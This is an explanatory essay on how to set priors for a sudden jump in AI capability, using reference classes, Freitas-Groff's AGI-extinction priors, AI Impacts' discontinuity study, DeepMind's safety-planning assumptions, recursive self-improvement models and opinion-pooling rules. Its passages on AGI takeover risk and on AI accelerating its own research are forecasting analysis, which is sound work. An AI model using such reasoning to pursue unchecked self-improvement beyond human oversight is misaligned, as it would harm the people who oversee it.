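Christiano grouped AI with ordinary industries because he expects progress in important, well-funded fields to be gradual on most measures. He argues that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people work towards it and try many approaches. They find most of the easy improvements early, so no single step is likely to be very large. He therefore thinks that anyone who makes an exception for AI needs a specific argument, like the one physicists had for nuclear weapons.

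Yudkowsky doubted that investors were so far-sighted. While the three were talking, markets were reacting to the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company. He had read about those troubles several weeks earlier. He argued that if prices can move that late in markets with many traders and few barriers to entry, we shouldn't count on companies to build weaker forms of AGI early enough to make its economic effects smooth.

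Another critic objected that whether a field is crowded depends on where we draw its boundary. Suppose 100,000 people work on AI and 12 of them discover a new technique that leads quickly to AGI. A gradualist could then say that AI was crowded but the new technique was not, so the theory had never ruled out the jump. If gradualists can redraw the boundary after the event, the theory is very hard to refute.

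Christiano responded by defining the comparison by task. He would be surprised if a technique few people were working on suddenly overtook the best existing one at something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. New techniques usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and in an important field they attract heavy investment well before they catch up. An observer can then track the performance of both techniques and see in advance that the new one will overtake the old. Another participant added that new ideas often keep an existing trend going, as when chipmakers needed one new method after another to continue shrinking transistors.

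Defining the field by its task makes the claim easier to test. However, the critic thought an AI system might become dangerous without the years of work that usually turn an idea into a commercial product, such as building a user interface and integrating it with a customer's other software. Christiano also accepted that small groups sometimes overtake a field, and said only that they account for a minority of progress. Ann and Bill would need to know how small that minority is, since a share of 2% would support Ann's position and 30% would support Bill's.

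### Base rates for extinction

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to use many reference classes at once to find a prior for AGI causing human extinction by 2070. That is a different event from a jump in capability, and either could happen without the other. His numbers therefore can't replace Ann's 1% or Bill's 30%, but they show what happens when someone collects reference classes systematically.

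He used six families of reference classes. He could use all six to estimate what share of resources an AGI might control, and all except governments and corporations to estimate the risk of extinction.

| Class | Weighted average for extinction within fifty years |
|---|---|
| New species much more capable than earlier ones | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% |
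| AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, biological attacks and other known threats | 0.005% |

The figures within each family also varied. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, which gives a figure of 50% if humans are the only relevant example of a new intelligent species. Freitas-Groff also averaged over all eight species of great ape, seven of which have caused no extinctions that he knows of, and got 6.25%. Averaging over about 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. The three calculations use the same extinctions and differ only in which species count as intelligent.

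For past inventions, he started with Jeffreys's prior and the fact that none had yet caused human extinction. After n harmless cases, that prior gives the next case a 1/(2n + 2) probability of causing extinction. The probability is 6.25% after seven cases and 0.6% after 81, close to the ends of the range he reports. He counted both individual inventions and broad categories of invention. Using categories raises the estimated risk because it leaves fewer harmless cases.

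He then weighted the classes by how informative he thought they were, giving the most weight to intelligent species and the next most to known extinction threats. An ordinary weighted average gave a chance of extinction of about 4%, while a geometric average, which gives very small values more influence, gave about 0.03%. His priors varied by a factor of nearly 1,700, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes.

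Freitas-Groff acknowledged that the work was rough and full of judgement calls. He found the complaint about reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of their results can indicate a reasonable range. Collecting the classes also shows what someone has to believe to reach a particular number. In his results, people should worry more about AI the more they rely on what humans did to other animals, but the results don't establish how much they should rely on it.

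### Whether the disagreement is philosophical

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) reach a more sceptical conclusion about a related question, whether AGI will transform society. They describe the disagreement as "subjective, philosophical" and trace it to three questions they think science can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, over what period we can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological growth will be exponential, steady or stagnant.

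Ann and Bill can define a jump by a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index without deciding whether the system is really intelligent, because that doesn't affect the score. They still have to choose how far back to start counting, since Sempere's estimate depended heavily on that choice.

Fisher and Severini discuss a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology as a whole to grow exponentially, and Theodore Modis, who expects it to follow S-curves that level off. Their examples suggest that evidence has some bearing on the dispute. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and forecast that it would level off at about 72%, though he described the forecast as notional. About 92% of Americans are now online. The historian Henry Adams made the opposite mistake in 1909, when he extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that the rate of technological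 progress would shoot up towards infinity by 2025. Failures like these can discredit a particular curve, so "subjective" is too strong a word for the whole dispute, but they are much less help in choosing the next curve.

### What the remedies leave to judgement

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with usable data works best when each class lies inside another. Ann and Bill could start with all technologies, then narrow the class to those since 1750, then to software, and then to AI systems. Each step makes the cases more like AI but leaves fewer of them. If none of 50 cases had jumped, a standard 95% upper limit on the jump rate would be about 6%. If none of five had jumped, the limit would be 45%, which is compatible with both Ann's number and Bill's. They would have to decide the minimum number of cases they need.

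They could also narrow the class to technologies with heavy funding or military uses, and then AI would be in the same position as Alfred. One response is to use only the features that correlate with the outcome. A house's price varies with its number of bathrooms but not with the colour of its owner's eyes, so a valuer should compare houses with similar numbers of bathrooms. But finding the relevant features takes a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no features divide technologies into 1,024 groups, but AI Impacts had only 38 trends.

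Weighting several classes avoids having to choose just one. Suppose one class gives a jump a probability of 1% and another gives it 30%. If Ann puts 90% of her weight on the first class and 10% on the second, her prior is 3.9%. Bill reverses those weights and gets 27.1%. They now disagree about the weights, which may be easier to discuss, but the frequencies don't determine those either. If the classes overlap, the same few events can also count several times. Freitas-Groff gave less weight to classes that largely repeated each other, but he had to judge how much they overlapped.

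Ann and Bill could instead write down their criteria before looking at any results. This is the best protection against the selective search that Yudkowsky complained about. Sempere did something close to it when he worked through a ready-made list of technologies. But anyone interested in this question already knows some of the results. Someone who writes "include military technologies", for example, already knows about the atomic bomb. Ann and Bill might also choose different criteria in good faith, and then neither would have a reason to accept the other's count.

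Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes much easier for people who make many predictions. Suppose two hospital models both fit the records, but one gives a group of 1,000 patients a 20% chance of readmission and the other gives them 40%. The hospital can count how many return, which will show that at least one model is wrong. The hospital can then correct the faulty model, so two models that survive such tests can't differ greatly over a large share of patients. This test requires a group, so it can't be used for a single patient or for a sudden jump in AI, which is also a single case.

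To get more cases, a participant in the LessWrong discussions suggested collecting many past questions about the future, recording what different styles of forecasting implied at the time, and seeing which did best. Ann and Bill could use the same records to test their criteria for choosing a reference class. A rule that had worked for canals, vaccines and microchips would deserve more trust than one invented for AI, as long as they thought forecasting AI was similar enough to forecasting those.

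## Adjusting a base rate for what is particular to AI

Sempere estimated from a count of past technologies that a technology has about a 10% chance of ever having a large robust discontinuity. For AI he raised this to about 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a jump. He wrote that he wasn't making the adjustment in a principled way and that more thought might change it substantially.

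His adjustment moved the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, which implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. He also doubled the yearly chance of a jump, from 1% to 2%, for a technology that does jump at some point. Together, the two changes raise the chance of a jump in the next ten years from about 1% to 5.5%. That is just above the 5% at which Ann and Bill's precaution becomes worth taking, but far below Bill's 30%. To get from 1% to 30%, Bill needs a likelihood ratio of 42.

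### What a ratio of 42 requires

One way to estimate the ratio for a feature of AI is to compare how common the feature was among past technologies that jumped and among those that did not. If 60% of the technologies that jumped had the feature and 20% of the others did, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 42 would need a feature that, for example, 84% of the technologies that jumped had and only 2% of the others did. Four independent features would together have the same effect if each had a ratio of a little over 2.5.

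The existence of an argument for a jump is weak evidence, because an inventive person can find something unusual about almost any technology, so Bill's estimate should depend on whether the argument is sound. He might think there is a 42% chance that some argument for a jump is sound, that a jump is 70% likely if so, and that it is 1% likely otherwise. That also gives him a 30% chance of a jump, and Ann can question the 42% and the 70% separately.

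### Arguments that AI is unusual

Before finishing its historical count, AI Impacts examined eleven arguments that AI capability is especially likely to jump. It found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. For most of the arguments, it listed findings that would change its mind.

The best-known argument for a sudden jump is that humans achieve far more than other apes despite being closely related to them, so a small improvement in AI might also make an enormous difference. AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for skill at physics or engineering, and that humans may not have been much better than their relatives at what it selected for. Engineers who aimed directly at human skills could therefore expect to build many weaker versions first. Humans may also owe their success less to individual intelligence than to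 language, which let them share discoveries. The steady rise in AI scores since GPT-4 fits this reply fairly well, because AI systems have spent years between useless and expert.

Another argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, so whoever found it might gain a huge amount of capability at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and that jumps have still been rare. Before changing its view, it would need strong reasons to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, may also be the simple algorithm already. In that case, developers mainly need more computing power, which usually grows gradually.

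A third group of arguments concerns thresholds. For example, a slightly better AI system may be the first that can replace a human worker. AI Impacts replies with the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would hardly jump. But AI Impacts acknowledges that the speed of bullets would jump, so its reply offers little reassurance to Ann and Bill if they define a jump by a technical measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

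The last main argument is that AI could improve AI. People have used their intelligence to improve almost everything except the human brain, but an AI system could work on its own successor, which could then work on the next. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate. It would find the argument strong if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Economists and AI researchers have since built such models.

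Two later findings weaken AI Impacts' replies a little. When it wrote them, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, and it called the base rate extremely low. Its finished study found 88 jumps of at least ten years, though in trends chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts had also said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure people had already been working to improve. Christiano's final estimate put AlphaZero about ten years ahead of trend in Go, which nearly meets that condition.

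### Counting a feature twice

Most of the replies point out that other technologies had the same feature and still seldom jumped. For example, some people expect a jump because developers could run a vast number of copies of the first AGI as soon as they built it. But every software company can copy its products cheaply, and a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already on just as many machines.

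If past technologies shared a feature, the base rate already includes its effect. Suppose half of all technologies have important thresholds, and 12% of those jump, compared with 8% of the rest. The base rate is then 10%, and learning that AI has thresholds should raise the probability that it jumps only to 12%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If every technology had thresholds, the ratio would be exactly 1.

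Bill would count a feature twice if he used it to choose his reference class and then again to adjust the result. Suppose he looks only at technologies with strong feedback loops and finds that 30% of them jumped, compared with 10% of all technologies. If he then multiplies his odds by 3.9 because AI has a strong feedback loop, he gets 62%. But he already allowed for the loop when he chose the class, so he should stop at 30%. Arguments can also overlap. The argument from the gap between humans and apes uses largely the same evidence as the argument from the benefits of larger brains, so Bill shouldn't multiply their ratios together.

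If no past technology had a feature, the base rate doesn't account for it, and we can't use past cases to estimate a ratio for it. The best candidate for such a feature is AI doing its own research. Better computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but people still did most of the research. Sempere noted that his probabilities might hold only as long as humans do the work. To estimate what happens after that, Ann and Bill need a model of how AI research produces progress.

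### Jumps relative to inputs and jumps in time

Google DeepMind has combined base rates with arguments about AI in its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company aims to prevent severe harm from AGI. Nanda, whose remark about priors began this discussion, is a co-author. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps if computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. If this assumption were false, developers could learn much less about future systems by testing current ones.

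Shah and colleagues begin with the outside view and cite AI Impacts' study as evidence that large jumps are rare. Like Christiano, they expect jumps to be especially rare in crowded fields. They add to his reasoning that researchers in such a field divide the work into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, the others still limit progress after a breakthrough on one. If a solution to one can make up for the lack of another, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, so it varies less than any one of them.

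Shah and colleagues then check whether AI has followed this pattern. In one study they cite, researchers predicted models' overall scores on broad benchmarks after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted a model's average error rate across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Scores on individual tasks are harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. The two they describe both followed a roughly tenfold increase in the computing power used for training.

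Finally, they consider reasons why future AI might be different. They find thresholds the most convincing reason, because an AI system's reasoning might become coherent enough for it to gain many abilities at once. They adjust only a little for this, since other fields also have thresholds and seldom jump, and the rule is not to count a shared feature twice. They call the evidence for approximate continuity "relatively robust" but don't give a probability.

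Their conclusion covers only jumps relative to inputs. If automated researchers suddenly supplied ten times as much research effort, a resulting leap in capability would still count as continuous, because research effort is one of the inputs. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance of a large jump in calendar time if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research. Ann and Bill would count that as a jump, because they measure jumps in years ahead of trend. The paper therefore supports Ann on surprise breakthroughs but leaves open a jump caused by automated research, which is probably the possibility that matters most to Bill.

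### A model of AI that speeds up its own research

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more ability an AI system gains for the next round when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He again compared the process to a nuclear pile. If returns were slightly above the critical level, economic growth would speed up gradually, but if they were far above it and the intervals between rounds were short, a single system could improve enormously before anyone had time to respond.

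The time between rounds of improvement matters as much as the return on each round. In the first nuclear pile, in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average. The reaction doubled every two minutes because some of those neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same rate of multiplication. An AI system that has to wait for new chip factories is closer to the delayed reaction, and one that can rewrite its own software is closer to the reaction without the delay. Yudkowsky intended the pile only as an illustration. He wanted people to write down explicit curves for the returns they expected, so that they could use history to rule some of them out.

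Economists use a model of this kind for research in general. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the research effort going into it, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much faster progress becomes when effort increases, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of doublings in software quality that result from each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as good can then do twice as much research, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

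*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) uses this model. Its co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson, who devised the semi-informative priors. The paper takes average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from earlier estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

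That still wouldn't be a ten-year jump. At the original pace, nine doublings would have taken about 40 months, so software would be less than two years ahead of trend. If the formula continued to hold, software would be ten years ahead less than two months later, because in the model progress becomes infinite after about 19 months. To be ten years ahead, software would have to be about two billion times better than when the process began. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down in the limit and that r must eventually fall below 1. So Ann and Bill can agree that progress would accelerate and still disagree about how far it could go.

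### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers have tried to estimate r from the history of software, and the results vary by field. For computer chess, Shah and colleagues report an estimate of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, with β unchanged, the same nine doublings would take nearly six years, and progress would keep slowing. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals include 1.

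These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew quickly during the years they cover, so some of the apparent return to better ideas may have come from more computers. This would make r too high for a world with a fixed number of computers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, and such counts depend on how the field is defined.

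Even a high r wouldn't be enough if something other than research effort held progress back. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if larger models require proportionally larger experiments, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. People may remain essential for some tasks, and even a vast number of automated researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for a few people. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity depends in the long run on the weaker of two effects of better software: how much it adds to the automated workforce, and how quickly it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do.

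### Measurements from 2026

AI developers have published figures on how much they use AI in their own research. Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completes there with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

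Such figures show how much developers use AI, but they don't directly measure how much faster research has become. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research team's time and AI does 80% of the coding instantly. The team then saves 32% of its time and works about one and a half times as fast. A hundredfold increase in the share of computing power used for AI coding could also have started from a very small share. In self-reports, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, estimated 1.4 to 2 times.

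*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such gains are large enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computers. Earlier studies, including one by Daniel Eth and Davidson for the research group Forethought in 2025, found that improvements in software aren't enough by themselves, so AI's own contribution to research would have to make up the shortfall.

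Their calculation follows one cycle of the loop. They assume that each doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency, because both have roughly tripled annually in recent years. In Epoch AI's data, a doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, an AI system that scores 4.5 points higher must double research effort again, which means each point must raise effort by about 15%, with continuous compounding.

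The leading Claude models gained 16 points on the index after February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent. If AI had no effect on productivity then and makes researchers four times as productive now, effort has doubled every eight points, a gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. With METR's figures, the gain would be only 2% to 4% per point.

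But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times. The later gain would be about 14% per point, very close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has probably been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

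The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year across all parts of AI development. If we use that instead of threefold and change nothing else, each doubling of research effort yields about 2.1 doublings of efficiency, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. However, research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, because OpenAI has quickly increased its use of AI coding systems, and that would raise the threshold again. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough is reasonable, but it could change if either growth rate is wrong.

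Even if the loop becomes strong enough, the acceleration may be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than with others, which could cause growth spurts. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power, cutting one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. AI might also improve rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and slowly at others. Ann and Bill would then see a jump on some measures but not on others.

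Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, and they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for the claim, so it isn't independent confirmation. Whitfill helped produce both the estimates of r in the first paper and the calculation in the second, and Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report that supplied some of the developers' figures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That title is compatible with the September calculation, because a loop that was too weak in 2026 could become strong enough in 2027.

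### Replacing one prior with several

Ann and Bill can use a feedback model to replace a single prior on a jump with priors on the steps that lead to one. For simplicity, suppose they consider only jumps caused by AI research.

| Question | Ann | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do nearly all AI research within ten years? | 20% | 70% |
| If so, will progress accelerate despite the obstacles? | 25% | 70% |
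| If so, will software get ten years ahead of trend before the deadline? | 20% | 61% |
| Chance of a jump by this route | 1% | 30% |

They disagree by a factor of about three on each question, which looks like a much smaller disagreement than 1% against 30%. They can also see what evidence would help. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, which would improve estimates for the second question. The third depends partly on how much room software has left to improve, which is hard to estimate from past growth rates.

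The parameters still need priors. Ho and Whitfill's intervals are Bayesian credible intervals, which combine data with a prior. Ann and Bill must also decide which field's history is the best guide to automated AI research, which is a smaller version of the reference class problem. Ann could choose chess because its data are the best, and Bill could choose one of the AI subfields because it is closer to the work AI would do. If the errors are normally distributed, the chess estimate implies about a 13% chance that r is above 1, while the highest of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals implies a chance above 95%.

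## Rules for combining the priors of several people

Ann and Bill can divide the question into steps and still start with different probabilities for each step. If reasonable people logically had to agree, this disagreement would show that at least one of them had made a mistake. Otherwise, a group that has to act on one probability needs a rule for combining its members' opinions.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

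The theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which prompted Nanda's remark about priors, requires agreement only when people share a prior and their posteriors are common knowledge.

Suppose Ann and Bill both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Ann then learns something with a likelihood ratio of 3, and Bill learns something independent with a ratio of 9. She announces 25% and he announces 50%. Each knows where the other started, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. They multiply the two ratios, get 27, and both move to 75%. This is higher than either announced number because each had evidence the other lacked. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

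The proof shows why the shared prior matters. If Ann's posterior for an event is common knowledge, there is some fact, also common knowledge, that guarantees she would have reached that posterior whatever she had privately learned. Her posterior must then equal the probability her prior gives the event, conditional on that fact. The same is true of Bill, with the same fact. Their posteriors must therefore match if they share a prior, but may differ if they don't.

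Ann's original 1% and Bill's 30% are in that position. When Ann tells Bill that she gives a jump 1%, he learns her prior but nothing about AI, so he has no reason to change his estimate. The theorem therefore can't settle a dispute about priors, because it assumes that both people start with the same one. It also assumes that both update correctly by Bayes' rule, that neither has learned anything false, and that all of this is common knowledge.

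Hanson's later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, describes a test based on whether people can "foresee to disagree". Suppose Ann expects Bill's next estimate to be higher than hers, tells him so, and still expects it to be higher after he has taken her warning into account. Two Bayesians with a common prior can't be in this situation, but Hanson notes that people often are, in experiments and in ordinary life. Either these people are irrational or rational people can have different priors.

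### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) argues that rational people should normally have the same prior. He starts from the fact that a prior must have come from somewhere. If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to give you odd beliefs, it would probably be irrational to keep believing that fleas sing.

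Hanson uses "prior" to mean the probabilities a person would hold before receiving any information. Much of the gap between Ann's 1% and Bill's 30% may come from what they have read and heard, which Hanson would count as information. His argument applies to any difference that would remain if they could share all of it.

To reason about where that difference came from, he imagines an earlier version of each person who doesn't yet know which priors people will receive. This earlier self has a "pre-prior", which gives a probability to every combination of events and assigned priors. Hanson's pre-rationality condition, applied to Ann, is

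q(jump | Ann receives prior p, Bill receives prior p′) = p(jump)

where q is Ann's pre-prior. In other words, if the earlier Ann learned which priors she and Bill had received, she should give a jump exactly the probability that her own new prior gives it.

Suppose a coin toss decided which of them started at 1% and which at 30%. The condition requires the earlier Ann to think a jump 1% likely if the coin gave her the low prior and 30% likely if it gave her the high one. But a coin toss has nothing to do with AI, so she should think a jump equally likely either way. She can't meet both requirements unless the two priors are the same.

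To keep a prior different from Bill's, Ann has to believe that she would have received a higher prior only in circumstances where a jump was more likely. She also has to believe that she can learn nothing more from Bill's prior once she knows her own. Hanson thinks ordinary explanations of why people differ give little support to these beliefs. If siblings inherit optimism by chance, for example, the optimistic one can't claim that she got the gene for it because optimism was appropriate. People who agree about how they got their priors should therefore have the same prior.

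Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, objected that Hanson doesn't explain how anyone could come to satisfy his condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post about their dispute, recounts Dai's example of a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will think that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot can know this and keep its prior without violating any law of probability. Hanson's condition rules out keeping the prior but doesn't specify what the robot should believe instead. Hanson replied that nobody should expect a complete procedure for becoming rational from any starting point, and that he was only adding one constraint to those already known.

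*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* partly defends Hanson by comparing his paper with John Nash's first work on equilibrium in games. It would have been unreasonable to demand that Nash also explain how players reach an equilibrium. But game theorists later found that players often struggle to reach one, which counted against the assumptions behind it. If nobody can explain how a person becomes pre-rational, that would similarly count against Hanson's condition.

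The objection matters to Ann and Bill because, even if Hanson is right that they should share a prior, they could satisfy his condition by both starting at 1%, at 30% or at any number in between. A commenter on the same post made a related complaint. He had no reason to think his prior was better than other people's, but he also had no reason to think the average was better than his own.

A modest answer to this complaint is that averaging beats tossing a coin to decide whom to follow, if we measure error by the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counting a jump as 1 and no jump as 0. If no jump comes, Ann's and Bill's errors average 0.045, while the midpoint of 15.5% has an error of 0.024. If one does come, their errors average 0.735 and the midpoint's is 0.714. The midpoint's error is 0.021 lower either way. Following whichever of them is closer to the truth would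 do better still, but they may have no way of knowing who that is.

### Linear and geometric pools

An opinion pool is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, warn that no single formula suits every occasion. The choice depends a lot on what the combined probability is for. A committee might use it only for joint decisions, while its members keep their own opinions, or the members might all adopt it as their own belief.

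Suppose two experts, Clara and Omar, give a sudden jump probabilities of 1% and 50%. A linear pool takes a weighted average of the probabilities, which is 25.5% with equal weights. A geometric pool, also called a logarithmic pool, takes the geometric mean of the odds. Clara's odds are 1 to 99 and Omar's are 1 to 1, so their geometric mean is about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9.1%.

The geometric pool is much more sensitive to extreme opinions than the linear pool. If Clara had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool would hardly change, at 25.0%, but the geometric pool would fall to 1.0%, below the 5% at which the precaution is worth taking. A group would want this sensitivity if Clara had excellent evidence against a jump, but it also lets an overconfident member decide the result. If one member says 0%, the geometric pool is 0% even if everyone else thinks a jump is likely.

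The linear pool's main advantage is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people assign to that event. Changing which other outcomes are listed therefore doesn't change the pooled probability of a jump, provided each person's own probability of a jump stays the same. Dietrich and List (2014) report a theorem in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that, with more than two possibilities, only linear pools both have this property and preserve unanimous opinions.

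Geometric pools lack this protection. Suppose the experts divide a jump into three causes: new algorithms, new hardware and new money. Clara spreads her 1% evenly across them, while Omar puts 48 of his 50 percentage points on algorithms and one on each of the others. Their total probabilities for a jump are unchanged, so the linear pool stays at 25.5%. But a geometric pool over the three causes and "no jump" gives a jump only 6.8%, because the experts disagree about the causes. The principle of indifference also gives results that depend on how the possibilities are divided.

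### DeGroot's model

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a group could reach a consensus without an outsider choosing the weights. Each member decides how much weight to give everyone's opinion, including their own, and replaces their probability with the weighted average. They repeat this with the new probabilities.

Suppose Clara gives Omar's opinion a weight of 0.2 and her own 0.8, while Omar gives Clara's opinion a weight of 0.4 and his own 0.6.

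| Round | Clara | Omar | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 1 | 10.8% | 30.4% | 19.6 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 22.6% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 16.3% | 19.4% | 3.1 |
| Limit | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

If a is the weight Clara gives Omar and b is the weight Omar gives Clara, the consensus is

(b × Clara's probability + a × Omar's probability) / (a + b)

Clara's starting opinion counts twice as much as Omar's because he gives her twice the weight she gives him. If they swapped these weights, they would converge on 33.7%. If Clara gave Omar a weight of only 0.05, they would converge on 6.4%.

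Weights like these guarantee agreement. It can fail in special cases, such as when each expert adopts the other's view completely and they swap opinions forever. The quality of the consensus depends on the weights. It may be better than an equal average if Omar defers to Clara because she has thought harder about AI, but worse if he defers because she is more senior. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and neither expert learns anything new about AI between rounds.

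### Updating before or after pooling

A group will want to update its pooled prior as evidence arrives. Suppose Clara and Omar both learn something that is three times as probable if a jump is coming as if one isn't. They could update separately and then pool, or pool first and then update. Ideally both orders give the same result, because otherwise someone who controlled when the group received the news could influence its conclusion.

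| Method | Before the evidence | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal linear average | 25.5% | 50.7% | 39.0% |
| DeGroot, with the first set of weights | 17.3% | 38.6% | 27.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.1% | 23.2% | 23.2% |

The geometric pool gives the same answer whether the experts' priors are combined before or after updating on the evidence, a property that statisticians call external Bayesianity. The evidence adds the same amount to the logarithm of each expert's odds, and therefore to the average of those logarithms. The experts can have unequal weights, as long as the weights are fixed and add up to one. Linear pools generally lack this property. DeGroot's model also lacks it, because its consensus is a linear pool whose weights come from the members.

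Dietrich and List think external Bayesianity is the right requirement only when everyone has the same information. If people have separate private evidence, even preserving a unanimous opinion can be a mistake. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, which raises their estimate to 10%. A linear or geometric pool also gives 10%, but the two findings together have a likelihood ratio of 121, which justifies 55%. If both experts had instead read the same article, 10% would be correct.

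For private evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling. When two people start from a shared prior, this amounts to

pooled odds = first person's odds × second person's odds / shared prior odds

The formula gives the same result whether one person updates on a piece of evidence before pooling or the whole group updates on it afterwards. But if two people update on the same evidence before pooling, the formula counts it twice.

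The formula also needs a prior that the experts shared before their evidence diverged. If Clara and Omar both started at 10%, the pooled estimate is 8.3%. If they started at 50%, Omar's evidence has not changed his estimate on balance, and the pooled estimate is Clara's 1%. If they started at 1%, Clara's evidence has not changed hers, and the pooled estimate is Omar's 50%. Like Aumann's theorem, multiplicative pooling works well for combining people's evidence once they have agreed on a prior. Most experts have some information in common and some of their own, so a group has to judge how much information its members share before choosing a formula.

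### Delphi and weights based on accuracy

In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts exchange reasons as well as numbers. They answer a questionnaire separately, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the arguments for them. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for them to change their minds and harder for a senior member to dominate.

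If answers move closer together over the rounds, the experts may have learned from one another, or they may only have felt uncomfortable about being far from the average. If Clara and Omar ignored the arguments and each moved a third of the way towards the average in every round, the gap between them would still shrink from 49 percentage points to about 10 after four rounds. A facilitator should therefore ask people which argument changed their minds.

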